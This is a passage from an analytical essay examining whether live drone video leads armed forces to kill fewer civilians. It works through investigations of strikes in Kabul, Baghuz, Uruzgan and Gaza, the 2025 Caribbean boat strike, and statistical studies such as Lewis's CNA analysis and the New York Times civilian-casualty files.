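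McKenzie argued, with some reason, that future strikes in Afghanistan would be different because crews would have time to develop a pattern of life. A week of watching would probably have shown Ahmadi driving to the same office each working day, evidence that eight hours could not supply. Another week of watching him carry water would have added nothing new. Without any extra watching, knowing whose office it was would have explained the passengers and the long stops.

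None of this shows how often strike teams are wrong when they say they are reasonably certain. To measure that, the armed forces would have to find out who was actually there after a large number of strikes, including those that nobody complained about, and they seldom can or seldom try. While the Kabul strike was under review, the Pentagon's spokesman knew of no option for sending investigators to the scene, according to Good Morning America (2021). The Pentagon assessed its 2025 strikes in Yemen from intelligence, imagery and public reporting, without site visits or interviews, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). An analyst who misread the video before a strike may also misread the video taken afterwards and take it as confirmation. In July 2016 American special forces bombed what they took for three Islamic State staging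 areas near Tokhar in northern Syria and reported 85 fighters killed. Years later, Azmat Khan's investigation, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, established that they had hit houses.

### No civilians seen, and no civilians present

Even if Ahmadi had been a bomber, the missile would have killed the seven children. The cell had reported two men, one in the car and one beside it. When analysts went back over the footage, they found a few partly hidden figures moving briefly in the compound. Said told reporters that a careful viewer could find signs of a child in the footage from two minutes before launch. According to Just Security, he later told the New York Times that footage from nine seconds before launch showed six people, two of them children. He thought the children were easy to miss unless a viewer was "no kidding looking for it". About 25 minutes after the strike, one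 witness learnt that civilians had been "masked in the courtyard".

A feed that shows nobody is evidence that nobody is there, but how good the evidence is depends on how often the feed would have shown them. Imagine a hundred similar houses. Civilians are inside 40 of them, and the video reveals them in half of those. Analysts looking at all hundred will see civilians at 20 houses and nobody at the other 80. Of those 80, 20 have civilians inside:

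0.4 × 0.5 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.25

A crew that has seen no civilians therefore still faces a one in four chance that some are there. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, the video would have to show civilians 92 per cent of the time when they are present, and to bring it below 1 per cent, more than 98 per cent. A camera that can't see through a roof won't come near these rates in a short watch. Looking again helps only if the second look could catch what the first one missed. Watching an hour later could help because someone may have come outside, but having a second screener study the same minute of footage adds very little.

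Israel confuses the two ideas in its account of the Gaza beach strike. The state told the court that the forces had used aerial video to confirm that no uninvolved civilians were present, and so expected no collateral damage. It also argued that nobody could have recognised the boys as children from that video. If that is true, the video could not have confirmed that no uninvolved civilians were present, because children on the jetty would have looked much the same as men. Krebs asks why the military relied on such a tool as its main precaution, and the state did not explain. The drone team identified three or four figures, but the attack killed four children and injured four more.

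### How staff estimate the harm to civilians

Staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian buildings, before a planned strike, and a hurried version before many other strikes. American staff follow a method set out in a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, a 2009 version of which is public. They first check whether any civilian or protected building lies within the weapon's likely reach. If one does, they check whether a smaller weapon or a different fuse would spare it. They estimate casualties only if people would still be at risk.

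Nobody can count the people under a roof, so the method uses typical figures for how many people occupy that kind of building by day or by night. Staff multiply the typical density by the floor area in danger and by the share of people there whom the weapon would probably kill or injure. For example, if a house usually holds two people per 100 square metres in the evening, and the weapon would endanger 100 square metres and harm half the people there, the estimate is one casualty. Staff then compare the estimate with the cut-off above which a more senior officer has to decide.

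This is better than assuming that an unseen family does not exist, but an average hides the range. A house that holds five people 40 per cent of the time and is otherwise empty holds two on average, but when a missile hits it, either five people or nobody will be inside. If analysts watch the house, see nobody and calculate as above, the average falls to 1.25 (25 per cent of five). Under pressure, they may be tempted to write down zero. Typical figures are also misleading on unusual days, such as the day of a wedding or when several families are sheltering in one house because of the fighting.

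Under the 2009 instruction, the method expressly excludes cars on the road, pedestrians and others whose presence staff cannot predict. A late arrival therefore counts as zero in the estimate, and protecting that person is up to whoever is watching the feed. If people come to a house at random, once every 20 minutes on average, the chance that somebody arrives during a 25-second missile flight is about 2 per cent. Over two minutes, roughly how long the Corolla stood in the courtyard before the missile hit it, the chance is nearly 10 per cent. Arrivals are not random when the target is a car pulling up at a family home in the early evening, because the people inside may come out to meet it.

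## When people in one strike see different things

One argument for video is that many people watch the feed, so one may catch another's mistake. That helps only if the correction reaches the decision-maker before the weapon is launched. The viewers may be on different continents and under different commands, with no direct line to one another, and they sometimes watch different feeds.

### Two drones over Baghuz

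By March 2019 Islamic State held only a small pocket around Baghuz in eastern Syria, with thousands of fighters and family members inside. Early on 18 March as many as 200 fighters counter-attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), America's allies on the ground. US Central Command later described the morning in a statement that Ryan Goodman annotated in Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike*. After six hours of fighting and dozens of air strikes, most of the aircraft overhead had run out of weapons and left. Some time after ten, SDF fighters at a position in danger of being overrun asked for help.

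The American strike cell saw no civilians on the feed from its one remaining drone, which was unarmed and had a standard-definition camera. SDF fighters reported the area clear, and the nearest American special forces reported that they could observe no civilians. An F-15 then dropped three 500-pound bombs. A videographer's footage suggests that troops on the ground may not have been able to see the group that was there. Three reports of "no civilians" are little stronger as evidence than one if none of the observers could see the right spot.

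The strike cell did not know that a second drone, with a high-definition camera, was overhead. *US military apologizes for misidentifying the bombs that may have killed dozens* (Schogol, 2021) cites a New York Times report that analysts watching the better feed had noticed women and children. In the Times account, staff at the air operations centre in Qatar watched in disbelief, and within minutes an Air Force lawyer ordered crews to preserve their video and reported a possible war crime. Central Command describes a "coalition" drone whose operator reported possible civilians several hours after the strike. The accounts differ on whose drone it was and how soon someone raised concerns, but in both, a camera was showing the civilians at the time.

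The accounts differ more on who died, even among people who reviewed the high-definition video. Military investigators first counted four civilians killed and eight wounded, and could not classify more than 60 other casualties because several women and at least one child in the video were armed. Eugene Tate, who reviewed the footage for the Pentagon's inspector general, told the Times that he saw a large group of women and children huddled away from the action and about two people with weapons.

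General Michael Garrett then reviewed the strike for the defence secretary, with 20 staff and 29 hours of video. According to Middle East Eye, he counted 52 fighters, including one child, and four civilians killed, and 15 civilians wounded. In the U.S. Army's *Executive Summary* (2022), Garrett finds that the ground force commander was repeatedly told there were no civilians in the strike areas and "through no fault of his own" relied on data that was not fully accurate. He finds no violation of the law of war and no cover-up, but criticises long delays in reporting. The summary does not explain which data were wrong, mention the second drone, or show how he came to count most of the 60 unclassified casualties as fighters. CIVIC (2022) asked the Pentagon to publish the full review.

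Garrett may well be right about the commander, who seems to have asked the right question several times, and the Times may well be right about the analysts. But that doesn't explain why an air force with a clear view of the group had no way to tell the commander what it saw.

After its first investigation, the military began requiring high-definition video for similar strikes and made strike cells coordinate with any coalition surveillance aircraft in the area. Goodman argues that this amounts to admitting that both precautions had been feasible before. The argument is convincing for coordination, since asking who else is overhead takes one or two radio calls. It is weaker for high-definition video, because most of the better drones had left to rearm and the SDF could have lost its position while waiting for another.

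### How a warning faded in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were searching the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, while aircrews followed three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians through the hills. The ground force commander came to believe that the passengers were Taliban fighters on their way to attack him. Readers can follow the warning almost minute by minute because Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale's investigation was thorough and a newspaper obtained the crew's transcript, published in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011). The geographer Derek Gregory does this in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on Geographical Imaginations, drawing on McHale's investigation.

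The screeners were at Hurlburt Field in Florida, and the crew of the Predator, an older and smaller drone than the Reaper, was in Nevada. The screeners typed what they saw into a chat room. The crew's mission coordinator read their messages aloud, the pilot chose what to radio to the air controller in Khod, and the controller told the commander. The screeners could not speak to the controller or know what the pilot had passed on.

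| Local time | What the screeners wrote | What the pilot told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36 to 05:38 | At least one child near a vehicle, then two children | Two "possible" children and a possible rifle |
| 05:40 to 05:41 | A man helped a child into the back of a vehicle | Potential use of human shields |
| About 07:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving and are too far away to be flanking | Nothing of this assessment |
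| After 07:30 | 21 men of military age, no women, two possible children; later, one adolescent | The same, with the children described as in their early teens |

The screeners had called the weapon "possible" but had reported the children without qualification. In the message that reached the controller, both were "possible". The pilot later told McHale that the crew added the word whenever it was unsure of a screener's call, but the controller could not tell whether the doubt was the screener's or the pilot's. The original wording is somewhat uncertain, because an intelligence sergeant who read the chat messages into the record from a printout maintained afterwards that everything had been "possible" before the attack, though none of the messages he read out included the word.

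The crew accepted signs of danger much more readily. In the Harper's Magazine (2017) extract, the sensor operator refuses to believe the report of a child and demands a still image, and the pilot complains that the screeners are quick to identify children but not rifles. When the crew saw no weapons, it took this as a sign that the men were hiding them. When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, the sensor operator said that this was what the Taliban do.

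At 07:08 the pilot told the controller that the crew could not tell whether the vehicles were flanking, meaning circling round to attack from the side, or leaving the area. Two minutes later the screeners answered that question, but the crew did not pass the answer on. When asked afterwards, the pilot said that continuing to treat the vehicles as a threat was "the most conservative call", because it kept the soldiers on the ground safe. This surprised one of McHale's investigators, a former brigade commander, who took a conservative call to be one in which nobody fires.

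The screeners were sometimes wrong. They reported no women, but there were women in the vehicles, and one survivor recalled that both men and women had got out to pray. When the controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers, the sensor operator guessed they were about 12 years old without consulting the screeners. The screeners then agreed, and later reduced the count to one adolescent. They may have seen something new or may have given way. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* reports that two of the dead were boys under five.

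A request for help also changed on its way up the chain of command. The commander had asked for helicopters as a precaution, using an informal label for a fight that might happen. That qualification was lost before the request reached the helicopter crews, so they took off believing that Americans were already in a fight. They had no access to the drone's video.

Meanwhile, staff at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar were watching the feed on a large screen. The officer in charge overnight had been in the post for three weeks and did not wake his superiors. After the morning shift took over, the new duty officer fetched the unit's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan asked how far the vehicles were from the soldiers and learned that they were 12.8 km away and moving farther away. He saw nothing that indicated a hostile act or intent. He also reasoned that anyone screeners could recognise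 as a child in such a poor picture must be quite young. He advised a show of force instead of a strike, and his commander, Lt. Col. Brian Petit, agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

This correct answer never reached the ground commander. His team had probably switched off its satellite equipment to save batteries, so to reach him Kandahar would have had to send a chat message to the drone crew and have the pilot radio the controller, who would then ask the commander to turn on his phone. The commander testified that between 08:20 and 08:30 he had told Kandahar he was about to let the helicopters attack. The duty officer insisted that no such message came and that Kandahar would have stopped the strike if it had. McHale could not settle the point because his transcripts of the commander's reports ended at 06:50.

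The helicopters fired on the convoy, killing up to 23 people and wounding 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). McHale concluded that the drone crew had ignored or downplayed information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force, and that the command posts had failed to give the commander evidence and analysis that it was not hostile. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) said the report found that the crew had led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. But the transcript shows that the controller heard about children several times, each time in words that gave him less reason to stop.

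### The house the soldiers had chosen

In Gaza a year earlier, the decisive fact was that the Israeli army's own soldiers had sent civilians to the house that was later hit. On 4 January 2009 troops ordered members of the Al-Samouni family out of their homes and told them to shelter in a relative's house, where about 100 people had gathered by noon. Early the next morning five men stepped outside to collect firewood. A projectile killed two of them at the door, and within five minutes two or three more projectiles hit the house, killing another 19 people.

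A United Nations mission led by the judge Richard Goldstone concluded that this was an intentional attack on civilians. The Israeli military's investigation, which Krebs examines, accepted the facts but attributed the decision to staff mistaking the firewood for rocket-propelled grenades in a grainy drone image. Goldstone largely accepted that explanation in 2011, and military prosecutors closed the case the following year without charges.

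The people in the war room also had communications from the ground battalion, including some about the order to gather in the house. Krebs believes that the image, which suggested an urgent threat, pushed this information aside. That is an inference, because the investigators did not disclose whether anyone had considered other sources. The battalion's message may have reached the building but not the person looking at the screen. In either case, a mark on the map reading "civilians sent here by us" would probably have helped more than a sharper camera.

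At the Al-Samouni house people apparently trusted an image over words, while at Kunduz they trusted a voice on the radio over the video. In both strikes they believed the source that reported a threat. The Uruzgan crew likewise gave more weight to evidence of rifles than to evidence of children. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that people accept an alarming report more readily than a reassuring one, whatever the medium.

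### The survivors of 2 September 2025

People can also disagree about a video they have all seen in full, even when nobody is under fire and no strike is pending. In their first strike on an alleged drug boat in the Caribbean, on 2 September 2025, American forces killed nine of the eleven people on board. About 40 minutes later they fired again and killed the two survivors, who were still at the wreck. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, showed the video to senior members of Congress that December.

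After watching the video, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said he had seen two men trying to right a boat loaded with drugs so that they could stay in the fight. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said he had seen two people in clear distress, with a destroyed vessel and no means of moving. Other members' descriptions of the video also differed largely by party.

The difference matters in law, because shipwrecked people are protected from attack as long as they refrain from hostile acts. The Pentagon's manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. But Cotton and Himes may not have disagreed much about what the two men physically did. Someone who accepts that the United States is at war with drug smugglers, and that the cargo is a weapon, can see an attempt to right the boat as a return to the attack, while someone who rejects those claims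 sees two men holding on to an overturned hull to keep from drowning.

Cotton's reading depends partly on assumptions that can't be checked against the video, such as that there were still drugs under the hull and that somebody was coming to collect them. Even if both were true, it is hard to see what threat the men posed to anyone at that moment, and Himes's description fits people in their position better.

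Later that month, Defense Secretary Hegseth refused to release the full recording to the public, so nobody outside government can check either account against it. The inspector general's inquiry may not settle the question, because it does not cover legality. A senior official later admitted that some of the eleven may have been victims of trafficking, which makes it less certain that the survivors were ever in a fight.

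### When senior commanders watch live

A commander who watches a feed can question a weak identification or notice a child. He can also arrive late, see only a few minutes of a long operation and press for action, and both happened in Uruzgan.

Colonel Gus Benton commanded the special operations headquarters at Bagram, one level above Kandahar. By his own testimony, he walked into the operations centre without waiting for a briefing and asked whether anyone had dropped a bomb yet. His deputy thought the ground commander was right to let the vehicles come closer. Benton disagreed sharply and telephoned Petit. Benton gave no direct order, but Petit understood him to want a strike. Benton believed the vehicles were approaching Khod, but they were driving away from it, and an icon in the corner of the video showed their direction. When McHale's team pointed this out, Benton replied that he had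 missed it.

Live video of a truck gives hardly any sense of how far it is from somewhere else, and others who followed the same feed estimated the time available very differently. The ground commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, an officer at Kandahar estimated 35 to 45 minutes, and a helicopter pilot estimated about three hours.

Benton's call does not seem to have caused the attack, because the ground commander decided on his own authority. But it did affect Kandahar, where an officer had proposed following the vehicles to see where they went. Benton's argument had made Petit unwilling to wait, which is partly why he chose to stop the vehicles instead. Cowan was watching the same screen as Benton, but he asked for a distance and compared what he saw with the rules. On this evidence, a senior viewer helps when he brings knowledge or a question that the crew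 lacks, but gets in the way or does harm if he only adds a second opinion of the picture.

Schulman interviewed advisers who had sat in on high-level discussions of drones, mainly under President Obama. Nearly all first praised the attention officials gave to the risk to civilians, and one called it "a very moral conversation". Several also described officials drifting into tactical detail, such as the choice of munition or how much fuel a drone had left, and trying to do the intelligence analysts' job. The officials spent less time on questions only they could answer, including whether a strike would help and what would happen if it failed. The advisers were insiders who generally approved of drones, which makes their criticism more credible than their praise. They mostly described meetings about policy and proposed strikes, where there is time to argue, so the attention to civilians they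 praised may not carry over to a general watching live video.

The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes an April 2011 strike involving personnel at four locations, in which a Predator killed two American servicemen mistaken for Taliban. Senior officers told the newspaper that drone technology had vastly improved their ability to tell friend from foe, but the article warns that video can prompt commanders to decide before they understand what they are seeing. The father of one of the servicemen later watched the video and told the newspaper that he saw only blobs in dark shadows.

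An official can watch a strike live without supervising it. Hegseth, the most senior viewer, has said that he watched the first strike of 2 September live and then left for another meeting, so he did not see the survivors and was absent when the hardest decision of the day came up.

### How a doubt can stop a strike

In Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. They could do so without anyone's agreement because they controlled the weapons. An Air Force lieutenant quoted by CorpWatch describes analysts stopping a strike remotely by reporting that a child has come out of a building and telling the troops to call it off. Unlike the screeners in Florida, these analysts can speak to the troops on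 the ground.

Standing may matter as well. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that the analyst who oversaw the screeners worked for a contractor, SAIC, and that McHale was surprised to learn she was not in the military. One of her colleagues told him that the crew's desire to engage targets interfered with its assessments. She sent two messages disputing the claim that the vehicles were flanking, the second more urgent than the first, but the mission coordinator dismissed both. Even a colleague with higher rank might have struggled to be heard, since a text message in a busy chat room is easy to answer and forget. Radio calls can also go unanswered, as the drone team's did before the second missile on the Gaza beach.

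Krebs proposes making disagreements over imagery visible to the people who decide. The Uruzgan commander, for example, could have heard that the screeners reported two children and the crew had not seen them, instead of "two possible children". He would then have known there was a disagreement to resolve. McHale recommended banning the term "military-aged male" because it had come to imply hostility. McChrystal agreed, but the journalist Nick Turse found the term still in use in 2013.

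A stronger measure would let any trained viewer halt a strike until the commander has personally answered the objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team proposes 100 strikes and has overlooked civilians at ten of them. A screener notices the civilians at six of the ten and wrongly believes she sees some at nine of the other 90, so she halts 15 strikes and misses four that she should have halted. If a drone were circling over a road and no troops were in danger, preventing six such strikes would be well worth nine ten-minute delays. At Baghuz, where an allied position was about to fall, a ten-minute delay might have led to allied deaths. The commander there would have needed to hear the objection within seconds, from analysts he did not know were watching.

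## Whether more video has meant fewer civilian deaths

Letting a screener halt a strike is worth the delay only if it saves lives, and video as a whole is worth using only if it does the same. The fifth premise of the case for video is that it leads armed forces to wrongly kill fewer people. Investigations of single strikes are poor evidence of this, since nobody investigates a strike that a crew called off after spotting a child. Testing the premise requires records of many strikes, and those records have serious faults.

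### What a fair comparison needs

The ideal test would be to give live video to a random half of a force's strike teams and compare the civilian deaths that each half caused. No armed force is likely to try this, so researchers usually compare drones with crewed aircraft as a rough substitute. But jets and helicopters carry cameras too, and their crews often attack what a drone has found. In Uruzgan, a Predator followed the convoy for hours before helicopters fired on it, so a count by aircraft type would attribute those deaths to helicopters. In *Playing a blinder* (Geographical Imaginations), Derek Gregory calls it a mistake to treat drone strikes separately from the air strikes that drones help to arrange.

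A fair comparison also requires similar targets. Suppose that drones harm civilians in 10 per cent of strikes on houses and 1 per cent of strikes on open ground, while jets do so in 15 and 2 per cent. Drones are then safer against both kinds of target. But if 80 of every 100 drone strikes hit houses, and only five of every 100 jet strikes do, drones will harm civilians in about 8 per cent of their strikes and jets in less than 3 per cent. The totals alone would make drones look about three times as dangerous. Differences in the rules of engagement, or in how crowded the country is, can mislead in the same way.

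The New America Foundation, an American think tank, listed 370 drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2013 and could confirm civilian deaths in 32 of them, or 9 per cent. If people of unknown status count as civilians, as the law presumes in case of doubt, the number rises to 75 strikes, or 20 per cent.

A worse problem is that armed forces often count civilian deaths from the air. Just Security's *Precision and Civilian Casualties* cites a study of 21 cases in Afghanistan in which ground troops confirmed civilian harm. The first assessment from the air had missed it in 19 of them. Someone had a reason to look into those cases, so the miss rate may not be as high everywhere. But a force that uses video both to strike and to count deaths will probably report fewer civilian deaths than one whose troops walk to the site, even if both kill the same number of civilians.

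### Lewis's study of Afghanistan

In May 2013 President Obama said that conventional aircraft and missiles were far less precise than drones and likely to cause more civilian casualties (quoted in Common Dreams, 2013). Officials seem to have believed this. The officials Just Security's article draws on generally thought that drones, used correctly, harmed civilians no more often than other weapons and almost certainly less often.

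A few weeks after the speech, a finding by Larry Lewis became public. Lewis was an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation with close ties to the US military. Using classified records of air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, he had found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties.

Many commentators misread the figure. Lewis explained to Gregory that it compares the share of strikes in which any civilian came to harm. When a strike did harm civilians, the average number of victims was close to the same for both kinds of aircraft. Nor did drones necessarily cause more casualties in total, because they flew far fewer strikes. If drones harmed civilians in 10 of 100 strikes and crewed aircraft in 20 of 2,000, drones would be ten times as risky per strike and still account for only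 a third of the incidents. (These numbers are invented, since the real ones are secret.)

The study's main weakness is its secrecy. In an article quoted in Emptywheel's *Researcher Exposes Government, Military Lies About Civilian Drone Deaths in Afghanistan*, Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who ran the Center for Civilians in Conflict, wrote only that drone operations were "statistically more likely" to cause civilian casualties. At Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter pointed out that outsiders could not see how the study defined a civilian or how Lewis had reached his explanation. She still thought the finding might well be valid, because the Pentagon has little reason to inflate civilian casualties. One reader replied that the Pentagon is not a single actor, and that some in the Air Force would be glad to see drones do worse than fighter jets.

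According to the press release reproduced in Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*, Lewis and Holewinski's organisation offered several explanations. Drone crews had less training in avoiding civilian harm than the crews of manned aircraft, had a narrow view of the ground, and worked in different places from the analysts studying the same picture. In a later paper, CNA (2018), Lewis adds that the chain of command was complicated and that information did not pass between its parts. Investigators found the same faults in Uruzgan.

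According to the 2018 paper, another cause was that forces believed the drone was safe because it had good sensors and a precise missile, and this belief "lulled" them into inadequate targeting procedures. If this is right, video saved fewer civilians than it might have because forces trusted it too much.

The gap may instead reflect the type of mission. Jets may mostly have bombed tree lines from which someone was shooting, while drones were used to hunt men in villages. But missions would have to differ a great deal to account for the whole gap. In a simple case, there are only two kinds of mission, one riskier than the other, and drones and jets are equally dangerous on each. Drones could then look ten times as dangerous only if the riskier missions were at least ten times as common among drone strikes as among jet strikes, and also at least ten times as dangerous as the other missions.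 This is possible, but mission type could more easily explain part of the gap and leave drones two or three times as risky as jets.

Lewis did not expect other wars to have the same ratio, but he thought the underlying faults would persist until someone fixed them. His study is strong evidence that a good camera and an accurate missile are not enough to protect civilians. It cannot show that video causes deaths, because the jets also had cameras.

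### The record in Pakistan

Defenders of drones can point to the fall in civilian deaths per strike in Pakistan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British organisation that compiled reports of strikes, recorded more than three per strike under President Bush and fewer than one under President Obama. It found no confirmed civilian deaths there in 2013 or 2014. Even if the Bureau missed some, the fall is large and suggests that drone crews can hit people in inhabited areas while killing very few civilians. Lewis cites another scholar of the same surname, Michael Lewis, who called drones the most humane form of warfare ever.

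The aircraft carried live video throughout those years, so having a feed cannot by itself explain the change. Researchers writing for Brookings attribute it to the near-certainty rule, which they say the Obama administration adopted in 2011, two years before it set out the policy formally. But much of the improvement came before the rule. In the Bureau's records, the share of strikes that killed civilians fell from 64 per cent before 2008 to 34 per cent in 2008 and 2009, and then to about 13 per cent from 2010. Better intelligence or a different choice of targets may have contributed as much as the rule.

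The rule and the video probably depended on each other. Without a view of the target, it is hard to be nearly certain that no civilian will die, but a drone crew with that view has little reason to pass up a chance to fire unless a rule requires it. Without the rule, crews spend their hours of watching on finding the target rather than checking for civilians.

A comparison of drone strikes in two countries supports this. CNA found that drone strikes in Pakistan were, on average, more likely to cause civilian casualties than military drone strikes in Afghanistan. The drones in both countries carried cameras, so the presence of a camera does not explain the difference.

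In July 2016 the Obama administration reported that its 473 strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The Council on Foreign Relations divided the midpoint, 90, by the number of strikes, then did the same calculation for Iraq and Syria, where crewed aircraft carried out almost all the strikes. The rate of non-combatant deaths per strike was about 21 times higher outside war zones. Zenko and Wolf had earlier used other data to estimate a factor of roughly 30, but they acknowledged that no source was wholly reliable.

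These ratios vary greatly depending on what is compared. According to Common Dreams (2016), the United Nations counted one civilian death for every 11 international air strikes in Afghanistan in 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Bureau's estimate for the 473 strikes was 380 to 801 civilian deaths, much higher than the government's. Reporters who went to bombed sites in Iraq and Syria found that the official count there was far too low. The last row of the table roughly corrects both official counts.

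| Deaths outside war zones, compared with | Civilians killed per strike outside war zones | Civilians killed per strike in the other campaign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, official counts | 0.19 | 0.009 | about 21 |
| Afghanistan in 2014, UN count | 0.19 | 0.09 | about 2 |
| Iraq and Syria, outside estimates for both | 0.8 to 1.7 | about 0.28 | about 3 to 6 |

Drones do worse in every row, which is some evidence against them, but the ratio can be 2 or 21, so it doesn't show how much worse they are. The campaigns also had different targets. The missions outside war zones targeted particular people, often where they lived or travelled, while many bombs in Iraq fell on fighting positions.

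### What reporters found at the bombed sites

The correction in the last row is based on an 18-month investigation by Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal for the New York Times. They visited nearly 150 bombed sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged (Corbett, 2017). The sites may not be typical of the whole campaign, and the multiplier measures how often strikes killed civilians, not how many civilians died. Even so, an error that large makes most comparisons based on official figures unreliable.

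Khan then obtained the military's own files through information requests and lawsuits. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) draws on these files and on visits to more than 100 sites. The files cover 1,311 reports of civilian harm in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military judged 216 of them credible, or about one in six, according to *Seeing War's Victims* (Consistent Life Network, 2022). The military usually rejected a report because the evidence was vague or because it had no record of a strike at that time and place.

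GIJN's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* reports the investigation's finding that confirmation bias led many strike planners to mistake everyday objects and activities for weapons or suspicious movements. In Ramadi in November 2015, American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position and hit the building. A later review found that the object was "a person of small stature", a child, who died in the strike. TRT World's *How flawed US intelligence in Middle East killed civilians for years* summarises this case and that of an Iraqi family of four whose car the military mistook for a car bomb in early 2017.

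Hours of observation did not prevent such errors. On 7 December 2016, coalition forces watched a building in Raqqa for six hours and concluded that the people there were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests. This was wrong, and the strike killed at least seven civilians, according to documents described by Airwars, a British organisation that monitors civilian harm. Airwars also found a strike in May 2017 that was carried out because of how fast a vehicle was going.

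In other strikes the military identified the target correctly but failed to notice the people near it. Persian Heritage's *Pentagon Documents Reveal ‘Deeply Flawed’ US Air War* reports that aerial video did not show people who were inside buildings, under foliage, or under tarpaulins or aluminium covers. Civilians often died even in strikes that staff had planned well in advance. Some deaths had nothing to do with what anyone saw. In Mosul in 2016, a bomb meant for one car hit three cars and killed three civilians, partly because the officer who approved the strike was saving more precise weapons for later ones.

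Better video would help more with some of these causes than with others. In Afghanistan, misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused, according to Lewis's 2018 paper. Sharper video might have prevented some of these, such as the case of girls cutting grass whose sickle soldiers mistook for a slung weapon, but it would have done little to protect families indoors.

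The New York Times files still cannot show whether video reduced deaths, because they cover only strikes that somebody complained about. Even if crews had watched for hours before many of these strikes, judging whether the video helped would require knowing how long crews watched before strikes that harmed no civilians. American forces carried out more than 50,000 air strikes in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria over five years, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar, and the files leave out nearly all of them.

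### Cities, nights and numbers of strikes

RAND, an American research institute, studied the 2017 battle for Raqqa in *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* (2022). The report emphasizes choices that commanders made before any crew looked at a building, including the decision to surround the city. Once fighters and residents could not leave, the coalition had to attack among civilians, with few Americans on the ground to find out who was in the cellars. Drone video might have improved the choice between two buildings, but civilians would still have been trapped in the city. The study also covers only one battle, so it cannot compare Raqqa with a similar battle fought with less video.

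Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism (ARIJ), a regional network of journalists, backed a much wider review. The review used Airwars' data to analyse 884 air operations by the United States and its partners in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia between 2007 and May 2025. Axadle Times reports that at least 3,336 civilians, including 1,286 children, were killed or wounded in them, using the lowest estimates and excluding disputed cases. The news report gives the children's share as 42 per cent, but its totals make it 39 per cent.

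Strikes at night or in the early morning caused the largest share of the casualties. Infrared cameras may have contributed, but Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on protecting civilians, offered another reason. He said that air strikes often support raids at night or around dawn, when a suspect is easier to find because he is at home, but his family is there too. Surveillance that establishes where a man sleeps can thus lead to a strike while his children are asleep in the same house. To separate the effect of darkness from that of the choice of target, researchers would need data on night strikes on empty roads and daytime strikes on occupied houses. ARIJ's review also gives no casualty rate per strike for crews with more or less video.

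The number of strikes and the choice of targets can affect civilian deaths more than any change in sensors. The Pentagon acknowledged nearly 500 civilian deaths in 2017, one in 2023 and two in 2024, according to CBS News. In 2025 it acknowledged 153, all from three strikes in Yemen, including 80 near a single port. Airwars and the Yemen Data Project put the toll of the same 52-day campaign higher, at 224 (Middle East Eye, 2025) and 238 (The Intercept, 2025) respectively. Between 2024 and 2025, the United States went from hardly bombing to bombing heavily, while its cameras got no worse.

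Video may itself encourage strikes. The scholar Ann Rogers, whose essay Gregory discusses, argues that drones bring more possible targets into view over longer periods, and that governments use them more readily because the risk to their own side is low. A government may well send a drone to a Yemeni village where it would never send soldiers. Gregory thinks Rogers is too willing to accept that Israel's attacks on Gaza discriminated between fighters and civilians, but her argument that drones make strikes more frequent doesn't depend on that.

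Counting only deaths also misses some of the harm from additional strikes. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* used mobile phone records to follow people near 74 drone strikes in Yemen between 2010 and 2012. About 5 per cent of them left the area within a day, and more than a fifth of those were still away a month later. Strikes that killed civilians drove out more people, but strikes that killed no civilians also had a clear effect.

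The strongest sign that surveillance can save lives comes from Afghanistan after 2009. General McChrystal's command made more use of drones and other sensors to build patterns of life before an operation. Planners also positioned snipers early to make soldiers less likely to need bombs. According to CNA's 2018 paper, civilian casualties caused by international forces fell, with no apparent harm to missions or soldiers' safety. Training and guidance changed as well, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to surveillance. But video was part of a procedure that worked, and it was used before there was pressure to fire quickly.

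### Kherson, where operators can see

All these records concern forces that said they were trying to spare civilians. Russian operators have used live video to find and attack civilians around the Ukrainian city of Kherson.

The weapons are small drones with a range of several kilometres. The pilot of a first-person-view drone watches its video through goggles and flies it into the target with an explosive on board. Other models hover and drop grenades. The picture can break up in the last moments, but before that the drone may be close enough for the operator to see a shopping bag or a bicycle. Operators often have little trouble seeing ground detail, which is a major weakness of a Reaper's camera at 8 km.

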